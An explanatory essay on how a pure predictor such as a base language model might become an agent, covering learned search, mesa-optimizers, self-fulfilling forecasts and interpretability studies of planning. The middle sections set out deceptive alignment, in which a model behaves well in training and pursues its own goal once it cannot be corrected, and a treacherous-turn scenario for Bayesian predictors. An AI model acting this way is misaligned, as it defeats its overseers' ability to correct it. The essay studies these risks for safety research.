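# How a Pure Predictor Could Become an Agent: Internal Search, Self-Fulfilling Predictions and Conditioning

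## What a pure predictor is, and what it would mean for one to have an aim

A pure predictor is a system trained only to predict what comes next, or to estimate how likely something is, and scored only on accuracy. A statistical model that forecasts rainfall is one example. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, also appears to be one during the first phase of its training, called pre-training, when it only predicts text. A language model that has had only pre-training is called a base model.

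Pure predictors interest AI safety researchers partly because a system that only forecasts does not seem to be trying to bring anything about, so people might get much of the use of a very capable AI from it without the danger of a machine that pursues goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls the careful use of such systems the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Researchers also worry that a network that begins as a predictor could become an agent, meaning a system that selects its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about.

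### How pre-training scores a prediction

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the network receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), illustrates this with the sentence "The answer is a question", which gives four exercises. The network should predict "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on up to the last word. Each exercise uses the real text as its opening, regardless of what the network predicted earlier.

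The penalty for each exercise is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after "The answer is a" the network puts 0.7 on "question" and 0.3 on "secret". If the document continues with "question", the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it continues with "secret", the loss is about 1.20. Had the network put only 0.01 on "secret", the loss would have been about 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalised much more heavily. After each batch of exercises, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

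Log loss suits this job because a network minimizes its average loss by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose "question" follows those words 70% of the time and "secret" 30%. A network that gives "question" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 if it exaggerates to 0.9 and 0.69 if it hedges at 0.5. In general, if the true frequency is q and the reported probability is p, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which calculus shows is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if a forecaster does best under it by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Not every reasonable-looking score qualifies. If a forecaster were simply rewarded with the probability it had placed on whatever happened, the honest report of 0.7 would average 0.58 and a false claim of certainty would average 0.70.

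In pre-training the proviso about outcomes holds, because the document already exists and no forecast can alter it.

A proper scoring rule determines the best single prediction, but not whether a system might make one prediction worse to improve others. Imagine a system that writes its own text and is scored by log loss on each word. It could accept a loss of 4.6 on one odd word that tips the text into endless repetition, then predict the next hundred words with almost no loss. Honest prediction, at 0.61 per word, would have given a total loss of 61 on those hundred words. A myopic predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never shapes one to make later ones easier. Hubinger and colleagues include this condition in what they mean by a predictor, and they describe pre-training as, on its face, a highly myopic objective. The reason is that, as in the exercises above, nobody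 samples the network's own words during pre-training and feeds them back to it, so making one prediction worse doesn't make later ones easier.

Myopia in this sense is compatible with looking far ahead. Predicting a chess player's next move may require working out where the player hopes to be ten moves later. janus writes in *Simulators* that a myopic training signal can still favour taking the future into account, but only to improve the present prediction.

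### Predicting an agent, planning, and being an agent

When people ask whether a language model "has goals", they often confuse predicting an agent with being one. Consider a network that predicts chess moves from records of games. It might do so by recognising familiar positions and outputting the moves that players usually made in them. Its outputs would then match those of somebody who is trying to win, even though nothing inside the network compares one option with another.

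A more capable network might predict better by trying out several continuations internally and giving a high probability to the move that turns out best for the player. It would then be using learned search, a planning procedure found by training that compares possible continuations or plans inside the network. The network would still be using this planning to predict the next move, so if the record shows that a beginner is playing, it should give a high probability to the blunder instead.

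A network that forecasts games would be an agent only if it chose its probabilities because of their consequences, for instance if it skewed its forecasts to steer games towards positions that are easy to predict. Someone who saw only its outputs on old games could not reliably tell whether it was an agent or a pure predictor.

The difference between predicting an agent and being one is easier to see with language. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's systems, completing a story about an office rivalry in which David, who secretly wants the same job as Linda, gives her a lukewarm reference. The completion requires some model of David's ambition, but it would be strange to conclude that the network wants the job. In *Simulators*, janus generalises the point as the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model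 whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, as skilfully or as badly as the text requires, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Much of the training text involves no agent, and predicting the year in a timestamp, for example, requires knowing facts rather than modelling someone's goals.

### What might be inside a language model

Pre-training scores only a network's outputs, so the loss can explain why a mechanism inside the network exists without showing how it works. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the mistake of inferring a network's internal workings from its training objective to assuming that humans must be thinking about reproduction when they do arithmetic because evolution selected them for reproducing.

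Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a language model might be. They then ask which could describe a model that predicts well enough to perform other cognitive tasks at human level or above, and discard four.

| What the network might be | How it would arrive at an output | Verdict for very capable models |
|---|---|---|
| A loose collection of heuristics | Many separate rules of thumb | Discarded: predicting humans should take some optimization |
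| A model of token transitions | Patterns in which token follows which | Discarded: good prediction needs a model of the world |
| A simulator of individual humans | Picks one person from a repertoire and continues as that person | Discarded: what people write depends on their surroundings |
| An agent with a proxy goal, such as grammatical sentences | Favours text that does well on the proxy | Discarded: a proxy eventually predicts worse than prediction itself |
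| An agent minimizing its loss | Selects the output with the lowest loss, given what the training set probably contains | Kept |
| An agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Selects a whole policy, and may predict badly now to make later predictions easier | Kept |
| A deceptive agent | Selects whatever serves some other goal, and predicts well in training in order to survive it | Kept |
| A general inductor | Weighs every possible source of the data and predicts accordingly | Kept |
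| A predictive model of the world | Infers the state of the world behind the text, and from it the likeliest next observation | Kept, and the one they hope for |

These verdicts rest on argument, not measurement. Three of the five survivors are agents. A deceptive agent stays on the list because predicting well would be a means to its goals, so its training loss could be as low as an honest predictor's. Hubinger and colleagues expect that we will learn how a model gets from its understanding of the world to its predictions only by inspecting networks directly, not from theory.

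The view in janus's *Simulators* comes closest to the last row of the table, and is broader than the "simulator of individual humans" in the third row. On this view, a trained model resembles the laws of physics, and the characters, arguments and scenes in its text resemble things that move according to those laws. Physics can produce an animal with desires without having any itself, and the same laws also govern rocks. A model can likewise produce a scheming villain, drop him when the scene ends, and continue with a shopping list. The essay calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra. It rejects the idea that the model is an agent that only wants to play roles, because such an agent would also try to make text more predictable, improve itself, and prevent its own shutdown. Alexander gives an everyday example on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A person who had to predict the text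 of a manuscript in Oxford might telephone the librarian, but GPT does nothing like this.

These observations are good evidence about the 2022 models that both writers had seen, but weaker evidence about later ones. Alexander expects the behaviour to stay the same however good the models get, but his argument is about what pre-training rewards, and a network can contain more than its training directly rewards. In the same essay, janus leaves open whether a predictive model would keep to the prediction objective or acquire a different one.

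A well-known opposing argument is that whatever can play any character well must be at least as capable as the characters, so there must be a capable agent with aims of its own behind the characters, as there is an actress behind her roles. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* uses the comparison with an actress, who can learn to predict every drunk in a bar without being drunk, to make the narrower point that predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one of them.

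The analogy does not show how machinery could become an agent with its own ends. There are two concrete candidate mechanisms, and each can be examined separately. We first need to identify the actual systems they concern.

### Which systems the question concerns in 2026

Most of the AI that people encounter in late 2026 is no longer a pure predictor. A developer can make a crude assistant out of a base model by prompting alone. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, so that the likeliest continuation is a helpful answer. That assistant is still a predictor. Commercial developers go further by optimizing the network on the Assistant's replies in post-training, reinforcing good ones and discouraging bad ones. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that early models such as GPT-2 learned only from prediction,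 while newer ones also learn from their accuracy on maths problems and from another AI's ratings of their answers. This reinforcement on outcomes favours outputs for what they achieve rather than for how accurately they predict existing text.

Researchers disagree about whether the post-trained network has become an agent. Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) for the idea that the network is still a predictor and behaves as though it had received a very specific prompt. They consider this plausible but uncertain, because a network trained on a single helpful character no longer has to keep everything it needed for general prediction. Gradient descent might reduce the character to its core optimization process, which the network would then run directly.

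An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a user's message that proposed flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The tilt appeared across 50 variants that swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin, whereas the base model typically stayed near 50%. An accurate forecaster would give both sides of a fair coin equal odds, so the post-trained model was not simply forecasting the user's text.

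This is not enough to infer a hidden agent, since a general habit of avoiding harmful subjects might produce the same numbers. Marks and colleagues do not think that such results settle where an assistant's agency lies. They also found that post-trained models, given text outside any conversation, mostly continue it much as base models do. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a bare request for a poem about cats as a line in a programming notebook and completed the file's formatting.

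Evidence that a deployed assistant has goals would therefore not settle whether a pure predictor can develop them, since reinforcement learning could have produced those goals. The question applies without this complication to base models and to systems meant to remain predictors, such as a forecasting service or a language model used only to continue text.

### Two ways a predictor could acquire an aim

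One way a pure predictor could come to have an aim is by learning to predict people who plan. People's plans shape what they write, so a network may predict their writing better if it can work out plans itself. To search among possible plans, it needs a standard for ranking them. While that standard is "what this author would do", the search remains a tool of prediction. But training could produce a network that ranks plans by a different standard, one that agrees with accurate prediction on the training data and departs from it elsewhere. Researchers call a trained model that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer.

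The other route requires no planning inside the network. Some forecasts change the events they describe. For example, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can make the bank fail. Several different forecasts of the same event may then each come true if announced. Theorists call these self-confirming forecasts fixed points. If training scores a system on events that its own forecasts have influenced, and adjusts the weights accordingly, it can favour weights that push events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The system would come to steer the world because steering lowered its loss, even though it was scored only on accuracy.

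## Why predicting planners could produce a planner with its own objective

A chess move, a letter asking for a loan and the first chapter of a detective novel all come out of planning, yet the record usually holds only what the planner finally played or wrote. Language models learn to predict such records. The argument that this could leave a model with an objective of its own runs as follows:

1. Text records the results of planning. People choose words and moves for what these will bring about, and often write down only the choice.
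2. Beyond some level of accuracy, predicting those results requires something equivalent to the computation behind them.
3. Training therefore favours networks that contain learned search, because they predict better than networks that only match patterns.
4. A search needs a criterion, meaning a standard for ranking one plan above another.
5. The criterion may persist when the predicted character changes, so that the network keeps ranking plans by it whatever text it is completing.

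Someone can accept that good prediction requires planning and still doubt that a network would keep a goal after the character who had it leaves the story. The claims about how difficult prediction is rest largely on arithmetic, while the claim that a goal would last depends on judgements about which networks training tends to find. Researchers disagree much more about those judgements.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

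Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) is the best-known statement of the point about difficulty. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who think a network trained on human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He asks the reader to imagine a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes.

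Suppose one line reads 8633, 89, 97. The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the network reads the product first, so it has to find the factors. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 25 primes below 100, its log loss on the first prime is ln 25, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). If it factors the number and assigns 89 a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The second prime then adds almost no loss, because it follows by division.

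A network can do better than guessing without learning to factor fully. Take the line 2021, 43, 47, and suppose the network has learned from earlier lines that both primes are below 100 and that the smaller comes first. The smaller prime must be under 45, since 45 × 45 is 2025, and over 20, since 2021 divided by 97, the largest prime below 100, is about 20.8. That leaves 23, 29, 31, 37, 41 and 43, and spreading probability evenly over these six gives a loss of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. To do better, the network has to search the candidates for the one that divides 2021 exactly. For 8633, the same estimate leaves only 89, so a network could get that line right without searching. Training reinforces any method that predicts well, including shortcuts like this one.

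Yudkowsky concedes that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, will not factor large numbers this way. Some lines may be impossible for any network to predict. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a scrambled string that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Anyone can write a page of hashes beside their original texts, but predicting the texts from the hashes would mean breaking the function. The difficulty comes from having to predict one particular line, since a forger could produce a believable line for either list using any two primes or any text.

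Ordinary writing has the same feature in milder form. Scientific papers report results that nobody could have predicted, and news stories report events that surprised everyone. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a transcript in which a physics professor thinks about a student's question and then answers. The transcript leaves out the thinking, so the network has to substitute something for it. People also spend hours writing a passage that the network must predict in a fixed number of processing steps per token, which Yudkowsky loosely puts at 200 for GPT-4.

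Yudkowsky also argues that an outsider must know a person well to predict a mistake that the person could make without any insight. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

### What the loss rewards and what a network learns

The most detailed reply is a comment under the essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The commenter agrees that next-word prediction doesn't limit a network to human-level ability, but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human. The commenter argues that part of what brains do is predict what the senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit either. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict detector readings produced by a vast number of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel, describing people as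 predictors of the next "sense-datum".

The commenter argues that humans and GPTs differ in what data they predict and in how much computation they can spend on it. Both face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to allocate limited computation to reduce prediction error the most. A network with limited resources would waste them if it tried to predict a person's random slips, which are like lottery numbers. Systematic errors are worth predicting, and the simplest way to predict one is often to run the process that produced it. The commenter also argues more generally that what a loss function rewards "in principle tells you very little" about what a system will do.

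Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the belief in a human ceiling. The commenter agreed that there is no such ceiling but maintained that comparing a task with "being a human" made no sense. Another participant later defended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by arguing that a network at human level still lowers its loss when it gets better at inference, so training keeps pushing it to improve. The critic did not dispute this. Both sides therefore agree that prediction goes on rewarding better planning, and the open question is how much planning ability a real network acquires.

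Some invented numbers illustrate which abilities training would favor. Suppose one token in a billion is a prime that the network could predict by factoring, which would reduce its loss on that token by about three nats. Averaged over all text, the reduction is about three billionths of a nat per token. Suppose also that a general ability to work out what people are trying to achieve reduces the loss by a tenth of a nat on one token in a thousand. The average reduction is then a ten-thousandth of a nat per token, roughly thirty thousand times as much. A network with limited capacity should therefore learn to follow people's plans long before it learns to factor numbers. The same general ability would improve its predictions of letters, novels, court records and computer programs.

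Training may still fail to find a skill that would improve a network's predictions. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a small planning task that Transformer and Mamba networks fail to learn from next-token training. The proposed remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens at a time. One artificial task doesn't show that next-token training never produces planning, but it is a reason not to assume that a network will learn to plan merely because planning would help.

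A network could also learn to plan from text in which people write out their reasoning. The critic of Yudkowsky's essay was unsure whether GPT-4 had learned clever algorithms on its own, because they help to predict people, or had absorbed them from writing that reflects them, and expected a mixture. A network that reproduces written reasoning plans in the text, where a reader can follow it, whereas learned search happens inside the network.

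Such planning could take place in either of two systems that Cleo Nardo distinguishes in a passage quoted in another comment on the essay. "Static GPT" is the network that turns a prompt into probabilities in one pass, and "dynamic GPT" is the running system that picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nardo thinks the static version is unlikely to have agency and the dynamic version is more likely to have it. Pre-training scores only the static version, so any search that pre-training favours has to fit within a single pass. When somebody uses the model to write, the search can extend over many passes, with the text serving as working memory.

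### Whose goal the search serves

The criterion in the search that factors 2021 is whether a candidate divides the number exactly, but nobody would conclude that the network wants factors. Such examples show that prediction can require an ability, but they don't show whether the ability comes with an aim. Chess is closer to the worrying case because the search criterion there is a player's goal.

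Suppose a network is trained on records of chess games with short notes about the players. In one game, White is a grandmaster who can give up her queen and force checkmate three moves later. A network that has learned only which moves are common might put 1% on the sacrifice, while one that follows the sequence to its end might put 90% on it. If she plays it, the first network's prediction loss is 4.6 nats and the second's is 0.1. In another game, Black is a father letting his six-year-old daughter win, so his likeliest move is one that loses without looking deliberate. Looking ahead is as useful as before, but the network now has to rank losing above winning for Black and predict what a six-year-old would notice.

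Predicting a player also means tracking what the player has noticed. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* gives the example of someone who leaves a piece undefended and watches the opponent overlook it. Because the opponent missed it once, the best forecast is that they will miss it again next turn, even though taking it is the strongest move.

The calculation that such a network approximates can be written down:

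P(move | record) = Σ P(player | record) × P(move | player, record)

The sum runs over the kinds of player who might have produced the record. The first factor is the probability of each kind, given the notes and the moves so far. The second factor describes what that kind of player would do, and any search happens in computing it. The search criterion depends on the player, so the network plans towards a win when predicting the grandmaster and towards a graceful loss when predicting the father. The criterion is borrowed, because the network infers it from the text and stops using it when the text moves on.

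A standing objective would be a criterion fixed in the network's weights that shaped its output whichever character it was predicting. A network with a standing objective of winning at chess would put too much probability on strong moves by the father, and one with an objective outside the game might bias its forecasts for both players. An observer could look for such an objective by changing the character and checking whether the preference changes too. The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues was roughly this kind of test, because it looked for the Assistant's preferences in the user's lines, though post-training had already shaped the model they tested.

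A goal that a model borrows from a character it imitates can still have effects in the real world. *How would a language model become goal directed* points out that a model imitating a person with goals will behave in a goal-directed way, and considers this fairly safe as long as the person has good aims. Imitating a hostile character would be much less safe. But a different prompt produces a different character, which makes a borrowed goal easier to control than one that persists across prompts.

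### When training produces a network that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for these questions. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, whatever its behaviour looks like. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

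Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for those with a lower loss. If it finds a network that runs a search of its own, there are two optimizers with two objectives. The 2019 paper calls training's objective the base objective and the network's the mesa-objective. For a pure predictor, the base objective is low log loss. The mesa-objective is whatever standard the network's internal search applies, and no programmer writes it down. Hubinger and colleagues caution that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running one kind of algorithm, and not a small agent inside it.

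"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides the influences on whether a trained network runs its own search into the task and the training method, and describes the conditions as very poorly understood. By its account, the network must be expressive enough to hold a search procedure, the search must help with the task, and training must be able to find it. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger gave two reasons to expect search: it is relatively simple, and it generalizes well. A table with a good reply to every chess position would be impossibly large, while the rules and a look-ahead procedure take up little space and work in positions nobody has played before.

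By these standards, predicting internet text looks like a task that favours search. The text is so varied that memorised rules must fail somewhere, and the people who wrote it were often searching for something themselves. A network that models how people choose already contains machinery for choosing. However, the limited number of steps per token restricts how deep a search can go, and simple rules of thumb are enough to predict much ordinary prose. Whether trained networks actually plan is an empirical question, and researchers have started to look inside them for evidence.

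Even clear evidence that a predictor searches internally would not show that it has a lasting objective of its own. The 2019 definition refers to an objective represented within the system. A network that adopts a new criterion for each character does represent an objective whenever it searches, but it never keeps one. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure to make coherent objectives likely. They call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The doubt about sufficiency is serious for a predictor, which has to switch between thousands of characters. Hubinger argued on the podcast that once a model selects among many options by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". That is true of each individual search, but it doesn't follow that the next search will use the same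 criterion.

### How a standing objective could survive training

Varied training data discourage standing objectives. Suppose a network always plans for a chess win and so gives 1% to the father's deliberately losing moves, where a good predictor would give 50%. It incurs an extra loss of ln 50, about 3.9 nats, on every such move. If one game in a hundred is like this, the average penalty is about 0.04 nats per move, and gradient descent will push the network towards working out what each player wants. But if the records contain no thrown games, the network that always plans to win and the network that infers the goal have exactly the same loss, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which is easier to encode.

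The 2019 paper illustrates the general problem with a maze. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and only testing it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. This failure is dangerous because the agent may navigate the new maze as well as ever while pursuing the wrong objective.

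Hubinger and colleagues offer humans as a loose analogy. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. The researchers say the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny and serves partly as a proof that such a divergence can happen. It fits a pure predictor imperfectly, because evolution rewarded creatures for acting in the world, whereas pre-training rewards a network only for matching existing text.

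A predictor trained mostly on short stories could learn a proxy, such as ranking continuations by how neatly they resolve the plot. This would work well on stories but badly on diaries, where most events have no neat resolution. Adding diaries to the training data would expose the fault. Broader training data leaves fewer simple proxies like this one, which is partly why the 2023 conditioning paper discards proxy-driven agents as a description of very capable models.

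But training data never covers every case. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger argued that the usual mathematical guarantees about generalization depend on new data resembling the old, and that real-world data keeps changing, if only because the date advances. In his view, training the model continually on each new item doesn't remove the problem, because the model still has to respond to each item before anyone can correct its response. He worries about a mistake so bad that nobody can correct it afterwards.

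His main concern is an objective that no training example exposes, because the model predicts well for reasons of its own. The 2019 paper calls this deceptive alignment. On AXRP, Hubinger explained how it might arise in a maze where a green arrow marks the exit:

1. The model learns to aim for the green arrow, which during training always stands at the end of the maze.
2. It becomes capable enough to represent the fact that it is in training, and that training selects for reaching the end of the maze.
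3. It works out that aiming openly for arrows would lead training to change it, so that it would reach fewer arrows in future. It therefore goes to the end of the maze even where the arrow is somewhere else.
4. After deployment, or whenever the people in charge can no longer correct it, it goes for the arrows.

Hubinger considers this a particular problem once developers have tested the model on unusual mazes and trained away its simple mistakes, because a deceptive model would pass the same tests as an honest one.

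For a text predictor, the equivalent would be a network that has a lasting goal and assigns accurate probabilities because inaccurate ones would cause gradient descent to alter its weights. Its goal must concern events beyond the current token, so the network must be non-myopic from the start. It must also know that it is a network in training, which it could learn from internet text about how language models work. Finally, it must have formed the goal before it learned to hide it, and until then the goal would have little use during pre-training on varied text, since the network's outputs affect nothing.

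The extra computation that deception requires is another reason to doubt the idea. A deceptive predictor has to compute the same probabilities as an honest one, and also represent its goal and work out that predicting serves it. With a fixed number of steps per token, an honest network could use that extra computation to make better predictions. This is a reason to expect training to remove the deception, provided the extra reasoning takes up an appreciable share of the network's capacity. If it takes up very little, for instance because the network has learned to always predict honestly until it sees a particular sign, the penalty may be too small to matter.

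### Is prediction the easiest objective to instil?

If the data cannot distinguish an honest predictor from a deceptive one, the outcome depends on what training prefers among networks with equal loss. Hubinger holds that it prefers simplicity, and his later work uses this to argue for predictors. Inner alignment means getting a trained model to pursue the objective used to train it. In the 2023 conditioning paper, Hubinger and colleagues claim that predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the prediction objective is simple.

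A network has much less to get wrong in learning to "give the most likely next observation" than in learning to "help people". Helping people requires some account of which people count, what helps them and what to do when their interests conflict, and a network can get any of these slightly wrong while still pleasing its trainers. A capable predictor needs a model of the world and of how events become recorded text anyway. Once it has both, it needs little extra machinery to find the most likely next observation.

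This is a good argument for preferring prediction to other training goals. It is weaker as an argument that training will find an honest predictor instead of a deceptive one, because a deceptive network's goal could also be simple, such as "more green arrows". That network would not need a separate instruction to predict accurately, since it could derive that from its goal and its knowledge of training. Description length alone therefore doesn't clearly favour either network. The honest predictor has a clearer advantage in computation, because it skips the derivation. So the case for expecting an honest predictor depends on how much training favours networks that need less computation as well as those that are simple to describe, which is still an open question.

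Appeals to simplicity can support opposite conclusions about whether a predictor would identify itself in its model of the world. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that an imaginary forecasting machine invented by Abram Demski would probably treat itself like any other object in its data, and would need special code to do otherwise. Hubinger, posting as evhub, disagreed. He argued that if the data contain enough information about the machine that it has to model itself, the network would contain its decision procedure twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. Because training favours compact networks, it should merge the two, and the network would then identify the thing in its model with itself.

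Maxwell replied that sharing machinery doesn't require a sense of self. People can assume that anything that looks like a stapler works like the staplers they know, without concluding that all staplers are the same object. He also thought that a model doesn't automatically know its own code, just as people don't understand neuroscience just by having brains. He and Hubinger never agreed, and their dispute bears on deceptive alignment because a network that can't tell that a description of a system being trained applies to itself has no reason to act on it. If Hubinger is right, the preference for simplicity that favours a plain predictor also helps to produce a sense of self, which is one of the ingredients of a deceptive predictor.

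### Agents among a predictor's hypotheses

A different objection applies even to a predictor designed to be honest. In a comment on Maxwell's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that some of the hypotheses such a predictor considers may themselves be intelligent agents with their own goals. She had in mind a Bayesian predictor, which gives a weight to each of many hypotheses about what produces its data. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened. It then blends the forecasts of all the hypotheses or samples from one of them.

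Suppose the predictor gives 99% of the weight to an ordinary hypothesis and 1% to one that describes an agent. If the agent's forecasts always match the ordinary ones, the weights never change. If the agent forecasts slightly better, assigning each observed outcome 1.01 times the probability that the ordinary hypothesis does, the weights become equal after about 460 observations, and the agent accounts for half the predictor's output. It can then issue one forecast chosen for its effect on the people who read it, which Kosoy calls a treacherous turn.

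The predictor will lower the agent's weight if the forecast proves false. For example, if the agent gave 10% to what happened and the ordinary hypothesis gave it 99%, the agent's weight would fall from 50% to about 9%. Kosoy argues that this correction may come too late if the forecast has already had irreversible consequences. If the forecast causes itself to come true, the agent's weight rises instead.

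The predictor in this example has no goals and updates the weights of its hypotheses correctly throughout. The problem would arise even if its objective were perfectly simple and perfectly instilled, because the agent's aim comes from a hypothesis about the data. Simplicity helps only by giving agents little weight at first, and the example shows that a small weight can grow if the agent predicts better than its rivals. An agent that merely copies the best ordinary hypothesis gains no weight relative to it, so much depends on whether being an agent ever helps a hypothesis predict better.

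Kosoy suggests that such hypotheses might turn up systematically because a sufficiently powerful predictor is likely to consider that its universe is a simulation run by another agent. That agent could then try to manipulate the forecasts. She attributes the underlying argument to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. This is the most speculative part of the case, because it requires a predictor that can reason about who might be simulating it and what forecasts they would want.

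The remark applies most directly to what the conditioning paper calls a general inductor, a system that weighs every possible source of its data. An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights and keeps no explicit list of hypotheses. Kosoy argues that any realistic learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense, but an approximation could easily be too coarse to contain a working scheming agent. A network that predicted people by running detailed models of them would come closer to containing one, since those would be working models of agents with goals.

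## What experiments show about planning inside predictive networks

Researchers found look-ahead in specialised networks before they found it in language models. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jenner's team could read the best moves up to three plies ahead (a ply is one player's move) from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead. But Leela learned by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained only to predict would also look ahead.

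A year earlier, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) had come closer to answering that in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next item in a sequence. The items were lists of numbers instead of words, and each sequence followed its own hidden rule, which the network had to infer from the earlier items.

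Von Oswald and colleagues found that their simplest networks, which had a single layer, had learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a simplified case, the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, where each number is the previous one times a fixed multiplier. Guessing 1 for the multiplier gives errors of 1, 2 and 4 on the items so far. Gradient descent would raise the guess to reduce those errors, and one step of size 0.04 moves it to 1.84. The prediction for the next item then rises from 8 to 14.7, nearer to the true 16. As sequences got longer, the predictions of standard seven-layer networks improved much as those from seven steps of a more elaborate version of gradient descent would, although the researchers had tuned that version for accuracy and not to match the networks.

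These networks therefore run an optimization process that nobody programmed, which von Oswald and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. It refines one guess rather than comparing several plans. Its criterion, low error on the items so far, stays the same from one sequence to the next, so in a sense the network has a lasting objective, which is to predict the current sequence accurately. The fitted rule exists only in the activations and disappears when the sequence ends.

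### Why reading a future word out of a network does not prove planning

An experiment on a language model could show that it compares possible continuations, that it works towards a goal taken from the text, or that it has a standing objective. Only a standing objective other than prediction would be the network's own aim.

Many studies rely on a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Even if a probe can tell from the end of a prompt which word the model will write ten words later, the model may not have planned that word, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has perfectly predictable future output but doesn't plan it. A probe can also pick up information that the network holds but never uses.

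Hanna and Ameisen used children's stories to test whether language models plan ahead. They gave several models the first sentence of a story, asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that position with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If those activations had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other story's animal. The models they tested did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The information the probes picked up therefore mostly didn't determine the animal, though the models could still have stored a plan elsewhere in the prompt.

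The stories' wording also gave no sign of preparation. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require causal evidence, which researchers get by changing the activations and watching what the model writes. They say that a model is planning a later word only if its internal representation of that word meets two conditions:

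- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write the word, more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write wording that leads up to the word.

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning, but the representation would not have affected the word in between, because the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital.

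### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known example of both kinds of planning comes from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how it completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a tool that splits activations into features, which each tend to respond to one concept. As Nainani and colleagues recount, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey's team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit", and the words before the rhyme changed too.

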